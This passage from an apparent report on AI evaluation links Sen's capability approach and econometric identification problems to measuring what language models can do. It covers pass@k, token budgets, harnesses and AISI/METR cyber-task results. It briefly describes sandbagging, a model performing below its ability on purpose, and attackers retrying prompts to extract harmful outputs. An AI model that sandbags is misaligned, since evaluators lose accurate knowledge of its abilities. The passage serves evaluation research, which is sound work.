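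Kreps began with a person's ranking of sets, rather than a table like Jill's, and asked when she would rank them as if she were using a sum of this kind. If the number of options is finite and the ranking is complete and transitive, two conditions are enough. She must never rank a set below one of its own subsets. And if adding certain options to a set brings her no benefit, adding them to a larger set that contains it must bring her none either. The states are then whatever possible preferences would account for her ranking, and she may not be able to list them in advance.

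The example also relied on exact odds, which may be hard to justify. Foster describes a more cautious rule, under which one set offers at least as much freedom as another only if its best member is at least as good as the other's best member under every preference the person might have. By this rule {teaching, engineering} ranks above {accountancy}, because 10 exceeds 7 in both states. The rule cannot rank {teaching} against {engineering}, because each is better in one of the two states. If Jill had only one possible preference, the rule would reduce to comparing the best members. If every preference were possible, one set would rank at least as high as another only if it contained everything in the other. The rule can therefore rank more pairs of sets when more is known about what the person might want.

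None of this supports Sen's claim about the lost lives B, C and D. If the person choosing was certain that he would always prefer A, Kreps's method gives the others no value, just as elementary evaluation does. The method gives even someone who values only results a reason to care about unchosen options, but only while they are uncertain what they will prefer. It also assumes that an extra option never does harm. Foster notes that this holds only if the burden of having more to decide does not outweigh the benefit.

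### Achievements or capability sets?

Economists who accept Sen's vocabulary can still disagree about whether to assess functionings, which are what a person achieves, or capabilities, which are what she could achieve. One argument for assessing functionings is that a person's life consists of them. She lives only one of the combinations of functionings open to her, and it would be strange to call her life good because of what she might have done. Sen concedes that concentrating on functionings is "to a great extent" right when the question is someone's standard of living.

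Achievements are also much easier to observe. Death rates, illness and literacy appear in ordinary statistics, whereas to know a capability set, an economist must find out about lives that people could have led but didn't. Sen himself relies on such statistics. *Freedom of Choice* compares South Africa, with a national product of 2,340 dollars per head in 1984 and a life expectancy of 54 years, with China, which had 310 dollars and 69 years. Sen says these figures measure achievement, but he takes them to indicate freedom too, because almost everyone who can live longer chooses to. That inference is weaker for functionings that some people want and others don't, such as having guests.

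On the other hand, an economist who looks only at achievements cannot tell someone who is fasting from someone who is starving. A government that aimed only to keep people nourished would have equal reason to intervene with both, although the person fasting needs no help and might resent it. Assessing capability sets leaves people responsible for what they do with their opportunities. It also detects losses that don't show up in achievements. Foster imagines that society has ruled out engineering for Jill as unsuitable for women, and that she then "chooses" teaching. Her salary and working life might be identical to those of a woman who chose teaching freely, so a record of achievements would show no difference.

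An assessment based only on capability sets has the opposite fault, because it counts two people with the same opportunities as equally well off even if one of them ended up miserable through bad luck or a bad decision. Sen takes a position between the two, giving special importance to the life a person actually leads. He also gives some value to the other lives the person could have led, but does not say how much.

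He also suggests bringing the two sides closer by describing functionings more fully. Choosing A when B is available can count as a different "refined" functioning from choosing A when B is not. Fasting and starving are then different functionings, and an economist who assesses only achievements can tell them apart. This makes the choice between achievements and capability sets less important than it first appeared, but it doesn't reduce the information the economist needs, because to record that a man is fasting, she has to know that he could have eaten.

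## Can a set of options be inferred from the option taken?

Suppose an economist asks 100 people whether they travelled last month, and 60 say no. Perhaps all 100 could have travelled and 60 preferred to stay at home. Or perhaps all 100 wanted to travel, but 60 lacked money, transport or childcare. The answers would be the same in both cases, and in any mixture of the two, so the economist can't tell how many people were free to travel. Economists call this an identification problem. Asking a million people would give a more exact figure for the share who stay at home, but wouldn't show why they do.

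### Why many answers fit

The economist Charles Manski set out a general version of the problem in 1977. According to *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a review of the field, he assumed that each person draws a set of options from an unknown distribution and then chooses from that set. Aguiar and Kashaev (2019), in *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets*, write the share of people who choose an option *y* as a mixture over every possible set *D*. Leaving out observed traits such as age and income, it is

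P(*y*) = Σ *m*(*D*) × *F*(*y* | *D*),

where *m*(*D*) is the share of people whose options are exactly *D*, and *F*(*y* | *D*) is the share of those people who choose *y*. The economist observes only the left-hand side.

If everyone in the travel example can stay at home, the only possible sets are {stay} and {stay, travel}. Nobody with the first set travels, so

0.4 = *m*({stay, travel}) × *F*(travel | {stay, travel}).

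The share of people who travelled equals the share who could travel multiplied by the rate of travel among them, and both of those factors are unknown. If 40% of people travelled, the share who could may be anything from 40% to 100%. If 80% could travel, for example, half of them did. In Harding and Sharadin's formula for AI models, the success rate is the chance of trying multiplied by the chance of success given an attempt. Those two factors are also unknown when testers can't see which outputs were attempts.

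More options make the problem worse. With ten destinations there are 1,023 possible sets, but the data consist of ten shares that must add up to one.

Economists usually want to learn about preferences rather than options, but that is also harder when the options are hidden. In *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019) point out that a person with only one option reveals nothing about her preferences by taking it. If everyone might have had only one option, economists can explain any data. They therefore assume a minimum number of options. If there are five possible options and everyone has at least three of them, each person must have taken one of her three favourites, because at most two options were missing.

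The economists applied this approach to car insurance, using households' choices of deductible, the part of a claim that the household pays itself. They knew which deductibles the insurer offered in general, but not which ones each household was quoted or could afford. They found that the choices of more than three in four households made sense only if those households had chosen from a limited set. Some would have been poor choices from the full list, and some broke the rule that people buy less of something when its price rises.

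That finding depends on the assumption that households weigh risks according to expected utility, the standard economic theory. Other economists had explained puzzling insurance choices by changing the theory of how people weigh risks. Barseghyan and colleagues kept the standard theory and instead changed what they assumed about the options people had. The choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and Barseghyan's team calls for more effort to measure people's options directly.

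Even when economists know everyone's options, they may be unable to predict what people would choose from a different set. *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling* (2026) shows that if economists assume only that people are rational, the data generally give only a range for each choice probability under a new set. The range can still be useful, as in the travel example, where the economist can rule out that only 30% of people were able to go.

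### Asking people about their options

The obvious remedy is to ask people what they could have done. *The measurement of capabilities* (Anand, Santos and Smith, 2008) describes several kinds of question that help. Some are directly about opportunities, abilities or constraints, such as whether a person can use a car when she needs one. Others are about what she does and why. A few are only about what has happened to her, on the assumption that nobody would choose it. For instance, researchers needn't ask someone who has been assaulted whether she wanted it to happen.

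In early 2005 a polling company put more than 60 such questions to about 1,000 adults in mainland Britain. One was whether they ate fresh meat, chicken or fish at least twice a week. The researchers gave the same score to people who said yes and people who said they chose not to, and a lower score to everyone else. Someone who was vegetarian by choice therefore counted as able to eat meat. A survey scored this way can distinguish people who choose to go without something from people who can't get it.

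The chapter prints the holiday question without this safeguard. It asks whether people normally have at least a week's annual holiday away from home, and anyone who doesn't scores zero, even if they would rather stay at home. Anand and colleagues nevertheless treat the answer as a sign of whether people can afford a holiday. This is the mistake in the travel example, and it shows how easily a question meant to measure people's options can measure their behaviour instead.

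To find out whether some people lacked options of nearly every kind, the researchers used latent class analysis, which groups people with similar patterns of answers. They settled on six groups. One, with about 8% of the sample, had the worst or nearly the worst average score on almost every indicator, and just over half its members had health problems that limited their daily activities. In a separate analysis, 17 of the indicators, including whether people felt useful and whether they could use their skills at work, were linked to life satisfaction.

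Many economists distrust answers like these because they are subjective. Anand and colleagues reply that people who agree to take a survey have little reason to lie, that much of the income data economists rely on is also self-reported, and that some capabilities have no objective measure. How safe a woman feels walking home depends on both the danger and how much risk she will accept. But their own results show that the worry is fair. Personality helped predict which group a person belonged to, and the researchers couldn't tell whether people with different personalities had different opportunities or merely described them differently.

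### Estimating what nobody can observe

Other economists treat a capability as a hidden quantity and estimate it from its likely causes and effects. In a structural equation model, the simplest version has two parts:

capability = effect of circumstances + unexplained part

achievement = weight × capability + error

The second equation applies to several achievements at once, each with its own weight. For example, a child's capability for knowledge might depend on her parents' education and the distance to a school, and affect her attendance and reading. If the achievements rise and fall together, the model attributes their shared variation to the capability.

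Krishnakumar and Ballon (2008), in *Estimating Basic Capabilities*, used a model of this kind to study the knowledge and living conditions of children in Bolivia. They allowed each capability to influence the other, found that the two were strongly interdependent, and calculated an index of capability for each child. In an earlier book, Kuklys also estimated a structural model from data on individuals, and used people's satisfaction with their income to work out how much a disability costs them.

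Achievements might also rise and fall together because of a shared preference, a problem for these models that better data of the same kind wouldn't remove. If some families care little for schooling, their children may attend less and read less even when a good school is next door. The model will count this as low capability unless the economist has included something that separates preference from capability, and she has to decide what that is before she can estimate anything.

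Nobody can observe a real person's capability set to check such an estimate. In *Estimating Capabilities with Structural Equation Models*, Krishnakumar and Chavez-Juarez (2016) therefore simulated people with different characteristics and capability sets, let them make decisions, and applied a structural equation model to the resulting data. Because they had set the capabilities themselves, they could compare the estimates with the true values. Such a test can expose a bad method, but a method that passes might still fail on people who make decisions differently from the simulated ones.

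Dagsvik (2012), in *Making Sen's capability approach operational*, objects that most empirical studies, including the survey work by Anand and colleagues, analyse achievements without representing preferences and option sets separately. He proposes a random scale model that represents them separately. It multiplies the average attractiveness of each option *j*, written *v*ⱼ, by a random term for whatever the researcher can't see. In the simplest version, the chance of choosing *j* is *v*ⱼ divided by the sum of the values of all available options.

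He extends this to hidden options with the example of people who are deciding where to live. The researcher sees which region a person picks, but not the particular combinations of job, school and childcare open to her there. If region *j* contains *n*ⱼ hidden options of value *v*ⱼ, then

P(region *j*) = *n*ⱼ*v*ⱼ / Σ *n*ᵣ*v*ᵣ,

where the sum covers all the regions she could live in. A region may be popular because it offers many options or because it offers good ones, and the choices reveal only the product.

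Suppose the north has ten openings with a value of 1 each and the south has five with a value of 2 each. The number of openings times their value is 10 in both regions, so half the people choose each. Half would also choose each if the two regions had equally many openings of equal value. To tell these cases apart, Dagsvik suggests a stated-preference survey, in which people choose between hypothetical options that the researcher describes. If the survey offers one opening in each region, a third of people will pick the north in the first case and half in the second. If a third pick it, the researcher can infer that the north has twice as many openings as the south, but not that it has ten. Sceptics reply that people may find it hard to judge lives they have never tried.

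In *Estimating capabilities with random scale models*, Andreassen and Di Tommaso apply the approach to a question close to the travel example, estimating Italian women's freedom of movement from the choices the women made. Their estimates, like Dagsvik's, depend on the assumed form of the choice model, so two researchers who make different assumptions could estimate different amounts of freedom from the same records.

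### Watching people choose again

One month of travel records can't distinguish people who couldn't go from people who didn't want to, but several months might. Suppose everyone who can travel is equally likely to do so each month, regardless of what they did the month before. Three explanations for the original 40 travellers then lead to different predictions.

| People who could travel | Chance that each goes in a given month | Expected travellers in one month | Expected never to travel in three months |
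|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 40 | about 22 |
| 80 | 50% | 40 | 30 |
| 40 | 100% | 40 | 60 |

Aguiar and Kashaev show that three or more choices by each person can be enough to recover both the sets of options people chose from and the probability of choosing each option. This holds if each person's set stays the same and either the number of different sets is small or the record is long. In American households' purchases of breakfast cereal, they found large differences between the sets from which people chose. Ignoring these differences biased estimates of how strongly shoppers respond to prices.

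But if all 100 people could travel and 60 never want to, 60 will also never travel, as in the last row. Aguiar and Kashaev exclude this possibility by assuming that people sometimes take each option they have. They explain that they need this assumption because an option that nobody ever takes may be unavailable, or available but always worse than something else. The assumption is plausible enough for cereal, though a man who fasts every day for religious reasons would violate it.

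Economists can also look for an event that changes people's options but not their preferences. Suppose that a free bus service starts and the number of travellers in a group of 100 people rises from 40 to 70. If the bus's only effect was to make travel possible for people who had no transport, at least 30 people must have been unable to go before. This narrows the possible range for the share who could originally travel from 40–100% to 40–70%. The assumption about preferences might be wrong, since a comfortable bus might also attract people who could have walked.

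An experimenter can avoid some of that doubt by setting the options herself. *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018) describes an experiment that varied both the options offered and the effort needed to consider them, which let the researchers detect when people were choosing from only some of the options. An economist who saw the same choices outside the laboratory might have concluded that the overlooked options were unavailable or unattractive.

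### Doubts about the whole attempt

Some economists think it would be better not to estimate option sets at all. Schokkaert sets out their case in *The capabilities approach*, starting from the fact that nobody can observe an option that a person did not take. Sen's "refined" functionings require less information. To tell a man who is fasting from one who is starving, a researcher needs some visible sign of whether he could have eaten, such as money or a full larder, rather than a list of every life he could have led.

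Schokkaert also discusses a problem raised by Kaushik Basu, that one person's options depend on what others do. If 100 people want to use a bus with 50 seats, any one of them could travel, but only 50 could travel together. An economist who added up individual option sets would count all 100 as free to travel. The same problem arises with anything scarce, including jobs and houses.

The survey researchers answer that they don't need the full set. Anand and colleagues want indicators of its size, much as a doctor can judge someone's health without a list of everything she can do. Schokkaert finds this work promising, and accepts that subjective answers can be useful if researchers handle them carefully. He still wants models of how people make choices, because without them the indicators describe people's situations but don't explain them. Researchers who use refined functionings need such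 models too, since education or income shows how free someone is only if the researcher knows how it affects her choices. Basu's problem is harder to answer, because even a perfect survey of each passenger wouldn't reveal the shortage of seats.

### From people to AI models

Researchers have used Sen's approach to study the people whom AI affects. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) uses it as a basis for ethics, and *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) mathematically models the functionings and capabilities of people who deal with AI systems. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) uses 400 human-written cases to test how 15 language models handle the unstated constraints on underprivileged people's lives. No published work seems to use Sen's framework to infer what a model itself could do from what it did.

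The comparison with capability evaluation is therefore an analogy, and nobody has tested it as a method. It doesn't show that a model has preferences or a welfare, or that an econometric estimator would work on a model's outputs. The counterparts are roughly these:

| Welfare economics | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Functioning | Observed output |
| Capability set | Outputs the model could produce under the permitted conditions |
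| Goods | Tools, token budget and information in the prompt |
| Conversion factors | Whatever governs how much the model gains from these, such as its training and its harness |
| Preferences | Propensities |

GPT-6 Astra got very different scores in two harnesses at the same reasoning setting, much as two people can lead different lives with the same amount of food. A model that tends to refuse a task may still be able to do it, just as a person who prefers to stay at home may be free to travel. Sandbagging, which is performance below ability that is strategic or trained in, is comparable to fasting, where a person could eat but doesn't.

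If a model solves 40 of 100 tasks, the number it could solve under the best permitted conditions may be anything from 40 to 100. Testers can try to narrow this range with the economists' methods, except that if they ask the model what it can do, they have to check its answer against other evidence, because the answer is itself just another output.

### Running the same model again

An economist can't observe the same woman in the same month both with and without a bus pass, so economists have to compare different people, or one person at different times, and assume that nothing else relevant differs. A tester who has a model's weights can start two runs from the same state and give one of them a better harness. If the difference in scores is too large to be due to chance, the harness caused it.

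Repeated runs of a model also suit Aguiar and Kashaev's approach better than repeated purchases of cereal do, because the weights stay fixed and separate runs needn't share any memory. But their assumption that people take each of their options at least some of the time would be dangerous in testing, because it rules out latent capabilities, which are the ones that the conditions tried so far have not brought out. A thousand runs with the same unhelpful prompt may all miss an ability that a different prompt would reveal.

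Testers therefore have to change the conditions, which is hard to do without also changing propensities. A prompt that describes the user as an expert chemist might give the model useful context, make it less likely to refuse, or both. If the score rises, the tester knows that the model can do more than it first appeared to, but not whether it had lacked context, had been refusing, or both. A "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse, is meant to change propensity without changing ability. If the ordinary version solves 10 of 100 tasks and the helpful-only version solves 40, the tester can attribute the difference to refusals only if the two versions are equally skilled.

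Economists can rarely run experiments this clean. However, a woman given a bus pass is still the same person, while Harding and Sharadin count a fine-tuned model as a new model, and its successes might come from the extra training.

### Sampling is not choosing

The usual rule for turning a language model's token scores into probabilities has the same form as Dagsvik's simplest model. If token *j* has score *s*ⱼ, its value *v*ⱼ is *e* raised to the power *s*ⱼ, and its probability is *v*ⱼ divided by the sum of the values of all tokens.

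The shared formula means something different in each case. In a random scale model, a person takes whatever she finds best at that moment, and the randomness represents things about her that the researcher can't see or that change from one occasion to the next. With a language model, software draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it may not draw the most probable one. A researcher with full access to the model can read the probabilities directly.

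A model's option set therefore has no natural boundary. Unless the software removes unlikely tokens, every short answer is possible in principle, as it was for the imaginary model UNIFORM, so testers have to set the boundary themselves by stating a success rate or a number of attempts. Anand and colleagues face a milder form of this problem with people. Whether a woman can walk safely at night is a matter of degree, because it depends on how much risk she would be taking.

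The 60 people who stayed at home either couldn't travel or preferred not to. A model's wrong answer has another possible explanation, because the model may attempt a task it usually gets right and fail by chance. Repeating the task under the same conditions deals with this cause of failure, but not with the others.

Dagsvik's point about hidden options applies more directly to AI models. Suppose a model has ten ways to say "yes" and one way to say "no", all equally probable. It will answer yes ten times in eleven. A tester who wants to know how strongly the model leans towards yes has to allow for the number of wordings, just as the economist has to allow for the number of openings in the north.

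### Whose options are they?

Welfare economists value a person's option set for her sake, which is why Sen objects to elementary evaluation, the practice of valuing a whole set by one of its members. His objection doesn't apply to people who assess the risk of misuse, because they want to know the most harmful thing somebody else could get out of a model, not how free the model is. They can reasonably value its option set by a single member. If one model can write a thousand harmless essays and one working plan for a weapon, and another can produce only the plan, the two are equally useful to somebody who wants the weapon. Counting options would rank the first model far above the second, even though the essays have no bearing on the danger.

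An attacker can try many prompts and keep the one output he needs, so the relevant member of the set is also not the one that the model produces most often. An average over ordinary outputs would hide the one he needs.

This way of valuing a set considers only the worst case, but a decision to release a model may depend on more than that. Expected damage depends on how many people could obtain the harmful output and how much skill and time they would need. The number of harmful options can matter as well. If defenders can block the worst method of attack, a model that offers five others is more dangerous than one that offers no others, even if the worst method was the same for both. Basu's problem also applies here, because the harm an output can do depends on what other people have done. For example, instructions for exploiting a software flaw become nearly harmless once everyone has installed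 the fix.

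## How much do prompts, tools and computing budgets change measured performance?

Anyone who can use a model can reword its prompt, connect it to tools, run it many times or let it work for longer, without changing its weights. The contribution of these changes to a score can range from almost nothing to nearly all of it. For example, a hand-crafted harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0.0% to 97.1%.

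### Prompts, reasoning and tools

A few solved examples at the start of a prompt show the model what the user wants and what form the answer should take. Form matters because an automatic grader can mark a correct answer wrong if the layout is unexpected. Clear instructions can do this too, though wording that works well for one model may work badly for another. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, therefore treats scoring and prompting differently. Testers should always score every model's answers by the same rules, but they may prompt each model differently if they want to know the most it can do.

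Step-by-step reasoning helps for another reason. A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token it produces, so a model that has to answer at once must fit a long calculation into a few tokens. If it writes out its working, each intermediate result becomes part of the input for later tokens. The model can then build on that result, and may correct a mistake before giving its final answer. Developers now train many models to reason this way by default.

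Tools take over work that a model does unreliably. A Python interpreter multiplies large numbers exactly, and a search engine supplies facts the model never learnt. Some tools also give feedback. A model that can run its own program can check whether it works. A scaffold joins a model and its tools into an agent, which works through a task by repeatedly choosing an action and seeing the result. Much of the benefit comes from keeping the model going when it would otherwise have lost track or stopped.

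A scaffold can also lower an agent's measured performance. AISI points out that pass rates show how often an agent fails but not why. An agent that refuses an action or struggles with a tool may not have reached the limit of its capability, and testers have to read the records of failed runs to find such cases. Even then, according to *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a pass rate alone does not indicate how much more the agent would solve with further engineering.

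### Counting the best of several attempts

Language models usually pick their tokens partly at random, so a second attempt at a task may succeed where the first failed. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

A model that solves a task one time in ten has a pass@10 of about 65%.

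Testers don't know *p* and have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of attempts. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives an estimator for *n* attempts of which *c* succeed:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain only failures. Suppose a model makes ten attempts and three succeed. There are 45 possible pairs of attempts, and in 21 of them both attempts failed, so the estimate of pass@2 is 24/45, or 53%.

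The simpler method of putting the observed success rate into the first formula, which gives 1 − 0.7², or 51%, produces estimates that are too low on average. For example, if a model succeeds half the time, its true pass@2 is 75%. In two attempts, it will have no successes a quarter of the time, one half the time and two a quarter of the time. The simple method gives estimates of 0%, 75% and 100%, which average 62.5%. The estimator gives 0%, 100% and 100%, which average 75%. It has no bias for any *n* of at least *k*, because each group of *k* attempts has a probability of (1 − *p*)ᵏ of failing entirely, and the fraction is an average over all the groups.

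The difference between the estimator and the simple method becomes small when there are many attempts. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) with 50 successes in 200 attempts, the estimator puts pass@10 at 94.8% and the simple method puts it at 94.4%. For a whole benchmark, testers average the estimate over the tasks. The number of attempts behind published figures varies a good deal. *PythonSaga* (2024) mentions one evaluation that used 200 attempts for open models but only 20 for models it reached through a company's interface. The estimates from 20 attempts are still unbiased, but they are less precise.

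Pass@k gives credit if any of k attempts is correct, but a user who makes ten attempts still has to find the right answer among them. A programmer can do this by running each program against a set of tests, but a patient with ten different diagnoses usually has no such check, so a high pass@10 is of little use to her. Even a model that guesses at random, like the imaginary model UNIFORM, has a pass@10 of 94% on questions with four options, because it doesn't have to pick out the right answer itself.

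Repeated attempts can bring large gains when answers are easy to check. METR quotes a report that the success rate of AlphaCode, an early programming system, rose from almost 0% with one attempt to over 15% with 1,000 and over 30% with a million. It also quotes Brown and colleagues, who found that on tasks with no automatic check, two common ways of choosing an answer (majority vote and scoring by a second model) stopped improving after several hundred attempts. The same difference affects misuse, because an attacker can tell at once whether a software exploit works, whereas testing a laboratory method takes materials, skill and time.

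### Seven benchmarks with larger budgets

Repeated attempts and longer single runs are two ways to spend test-time compute, the computation a model may use on a task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured both, using 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. The researchers, most of them at AISI, ran their main experiment on three successive models each from Anthropic and OpenAI, using five benchmarks and the same simple scaffold. They added earlier results from two cybersecurity benchmarks, one covering ten models and the other five.

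They made three changes to the usual test conditions:

1. **Larger budgets.** Each run in the main experiment could use between 5 million and 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. The cyber runs could use 50 million or 100 million.
2. **Context compaction.** When the record of a run passed 130,000 tokens in the main experiment, the model wrote a summary to replace the older part.
3. **Repeated submission.** The model could submit up to 999 answers in a run. In half the runs it learnt whether each answer was right, and in the other half it learnt only that its answer had been saved. A second model ended the run if the answers began to repeat.

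The table gives the average gain from the budget increase. Each starting budget is the highest that published evaluations typically use, converted to tokens where necessary. The last column gives that gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Budget in tokens | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1m to 10m | 11.7 | about 12 |
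| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 to 5m | 11.9 | about 6 |
| TerminalBench (work in a computer's command line) | 7.3m to 10m | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 16m to 30m | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10m | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

TerminalBench looks insensitive to the budget because the budget grew so little. All six models were still improving at 10 million tokens, and the gain per tenfold increase was close to that on FrontierMath. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which starts from a lower budget, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. Published software evaluations often understate performance only slightly because they already allow large budgets.

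The FrontierMath figure of 11.7 points is uncertain. McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 of the benchmark's problems, so the figure amounts to between one and two problems, and they give it a margin of ±11 points. The newer models may also have seen some of the problems in training.

On both cyber benchmarks, most models were still improving when the token budget ran out. The first has 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model must exploit a weakness in a system to find a hidden piece of text. All ten models tested on it were still improving at 50 million tokens. The second, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. Three of the five models tested on it were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest had levelled off, apparently because it could get no further, and the newest, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, had levelled off after completing most of the steps.

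Extra tokens didn't improve scores on HealthBench, where every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. Nearly all the runs ended because the model was repeating itself, so a lack of budget can't explain the plateau. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the models may have lacked the medical knowledge, the grader may have been unable to recognise better answers, or the scaffold may have been wrong for the task. A flat curve is evidence only about this way of using tokens, and other ways might still help.

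### When more submissions help

McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submission raised scores on all five main benchmarks. The average gain from the first submission to the best level reached was 6 points on FrontierMath, 10 on TerminalBench, 14 on both HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. Feedback on whether an answer was right made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where the gain was 25 points with it and 9 without. Feedback also helped significantly on SWE-Bench Pro, but not on the other three.

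The scoring behind these gains was lenient. A run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even if the model had no feedback and later replaced the right answer with a wrong one. When the researchers counted only the first or only the last submission in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench. They didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct answer there kept it. Feedback on correctness is realistic for programming, where users can run tests, but someone who asks an expert question usually doesn't already know the answer.

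The researchers also compared one long run with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget. At the largest budgets, ten runs did better on average on every benchmark. The success rate rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, but it rose by only 3 to 6 percentage points on the rest. Splitting a small budget can lower performance, because each run may end before it makes much progress. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten runs did better than one only when the total budget reached 23 million to 30 million tokens.

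The improvement on the exam seems solid. The language model GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, and according to two stronger models that rechecked a sample, it wrongly accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect answers. The grader's HealthBench scores were much noisier. McFadyen and colleagues argue that errors in both directions should cancel out, but this is doubtful when a task counts as solved if any of ten runs passes, because a single mistaken pass is enough. Some of the 28-point gain may therefore come from grading errors.

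Newer models mostly gained less from splitting the budget across several runs and got more out of a single long run. At large budgets, they also solved harder tasks than older models did, and solved them more consistently. Testing at a low budget can therefore underestimate newer models more than older ones, making progress look slower than it is.

Compaction was on in every run of the experiment, so the results don't show how much it contributed. The experiment also used only one scaffold, and a better one might have changed both the scores and the shape of the curves.

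### Late successes in cyber tasks

AISI had already seen signs of this in its cybersecurity work with Irregular, an AI security company. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, each organisation ran models from before and during November 2025 on its own private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns (steps of the agent's loop). The newer models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, while the older ones gained less from the extra budget. About 8% of AISI's tasks were unsolved at 10 million tokens but solved at 50 million.

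AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In its hypothetical example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That is a gain of about 5 points per doubling, so another 5 points would take another 50 million tokens. The two organisations publish their success rates as curves and warn that they had too few runs to estimate any single rate precisely.

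An AISI run at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, and some of Irregular's hardest tasks cost nearly $100. Testing becomes expensive because many tasks are repeated several times. To choose a budget, Irregular suggests looking at the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This is very high at small budgets because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then eventually rises again as the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is the most economical for a user, but it is a poor place to stop when looking for dangerous abilities, because a determined attacker might pay more for a success.

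Later work by AISI helps explain why successes come so late. In cyber and software tasks, the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, so a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the best current models could reach an 80% success rate on cyber tasks that take a person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they could reach the same rate on tasks that take about 14 hours.

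### A score for every budget

Since the score depends on the budget, METR proposes starting from a curve. In its 2026 review of capability metrics, METR writes an agent's score as *s*(*x*), where *x* is expenditure in money, tokens or time. Published results then reduce this curve to a single number in different ways, and each way loses something. Consider two imaginary agents:

| Spending per task | $1 | $10 | $100 | $1,000 |
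|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 30% | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| Agent B | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% |

Most evaluations report scores at one fixed budget, but the ranking of agents can depend on the budget. For example, agent A might score higher than agent B at $10 and lower at $100. A score at one budget also doesn't show whether spending more would have raised it. Fixing the budget loses little information if scores level off early, and a low budget can help distinguish agents that would all score close to 100% at a higher one.

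Testers can instead raise the budget until the score levels off, and report that score. A levels off at 42%. B hasn't levelled off by 1,000 dollars, so any score reported for it would depend on where the testers stopped. This method also leaves out the price, so an agent that reaches 42% for a dollar would get the same result as A, although far more people could afford to use it.

The third option is to report the cost of reaching a fixed score. Reaching 30% costs $1 with A and $10 with B, which makes A look ten times better. Reaching 50% costs $100 with B, and A can't reach it at any of these prices. This metric suits questions about how fast AI is getting cheaper, but it doesn't measure performance above the target score. METR thinks this omission matters because new models seem to reach some scores that earlier models could hardly have reached at any price.

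Where scores keep rising with spending, METR suggests also reporting the rate of return, such as the points gained for each tenfold increase in spending. It also compares how agents' and people's performance changes with spending. The "expenditure horizon" is the largest budget at which the agent still does at least as well as a person with the same budget. If the agent is better at every budget, the horizon is infinite. METR thinks that on most tasks today, agents do relatively well at low spending and people gain more as spending rises.

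The cheapest way to measure a curve of performance against budget is to let an agent run for a long time and record its score along the way. But an agent that expects to have $1,000 might spend the first $100 exploring, and so score lower at that point than it would in a separate run where it knew it had only $100. The two methods agree only if the agent doesn't plan around its budget, and METR says it is unclear how much they differ in practice.

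### Elicitation measured in training compute

Researchers also measure an improvement by how much extra training compute would produce it, which they call the compute-equivalent gain. If a prompt or tool raises a score as much as training with ten times the compute would, the gain is 10. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues estimated gains of between 5 and 20 for enhancements of this kind, and AISI gives the same range in its elicitation protocol. The estimate predates reasoning models, whose developers have built one of the main enhancements into training.

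More recent figures are similar in size. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) reports that reasoning models had a compute-equivalent gain of about 10 on three benchmarks in science and mathematics. It also compares the leading models in different ranges of training compute. To score 70% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens, while models trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. (The post gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times, but its own token counts give 14.) The models also differed in age and design, so training compute may not explain the whole gap.

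How much training computation extra tokens can replace depends on the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, one trained with nine times as much computation as the other. On SciCode, which tests scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token, while on tau2-bench the smaller one gained more. Scores also levelled off in every period studied, so a smaller model may be unable to reach some scores however many tokens it uses.

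### Rules for a fair search

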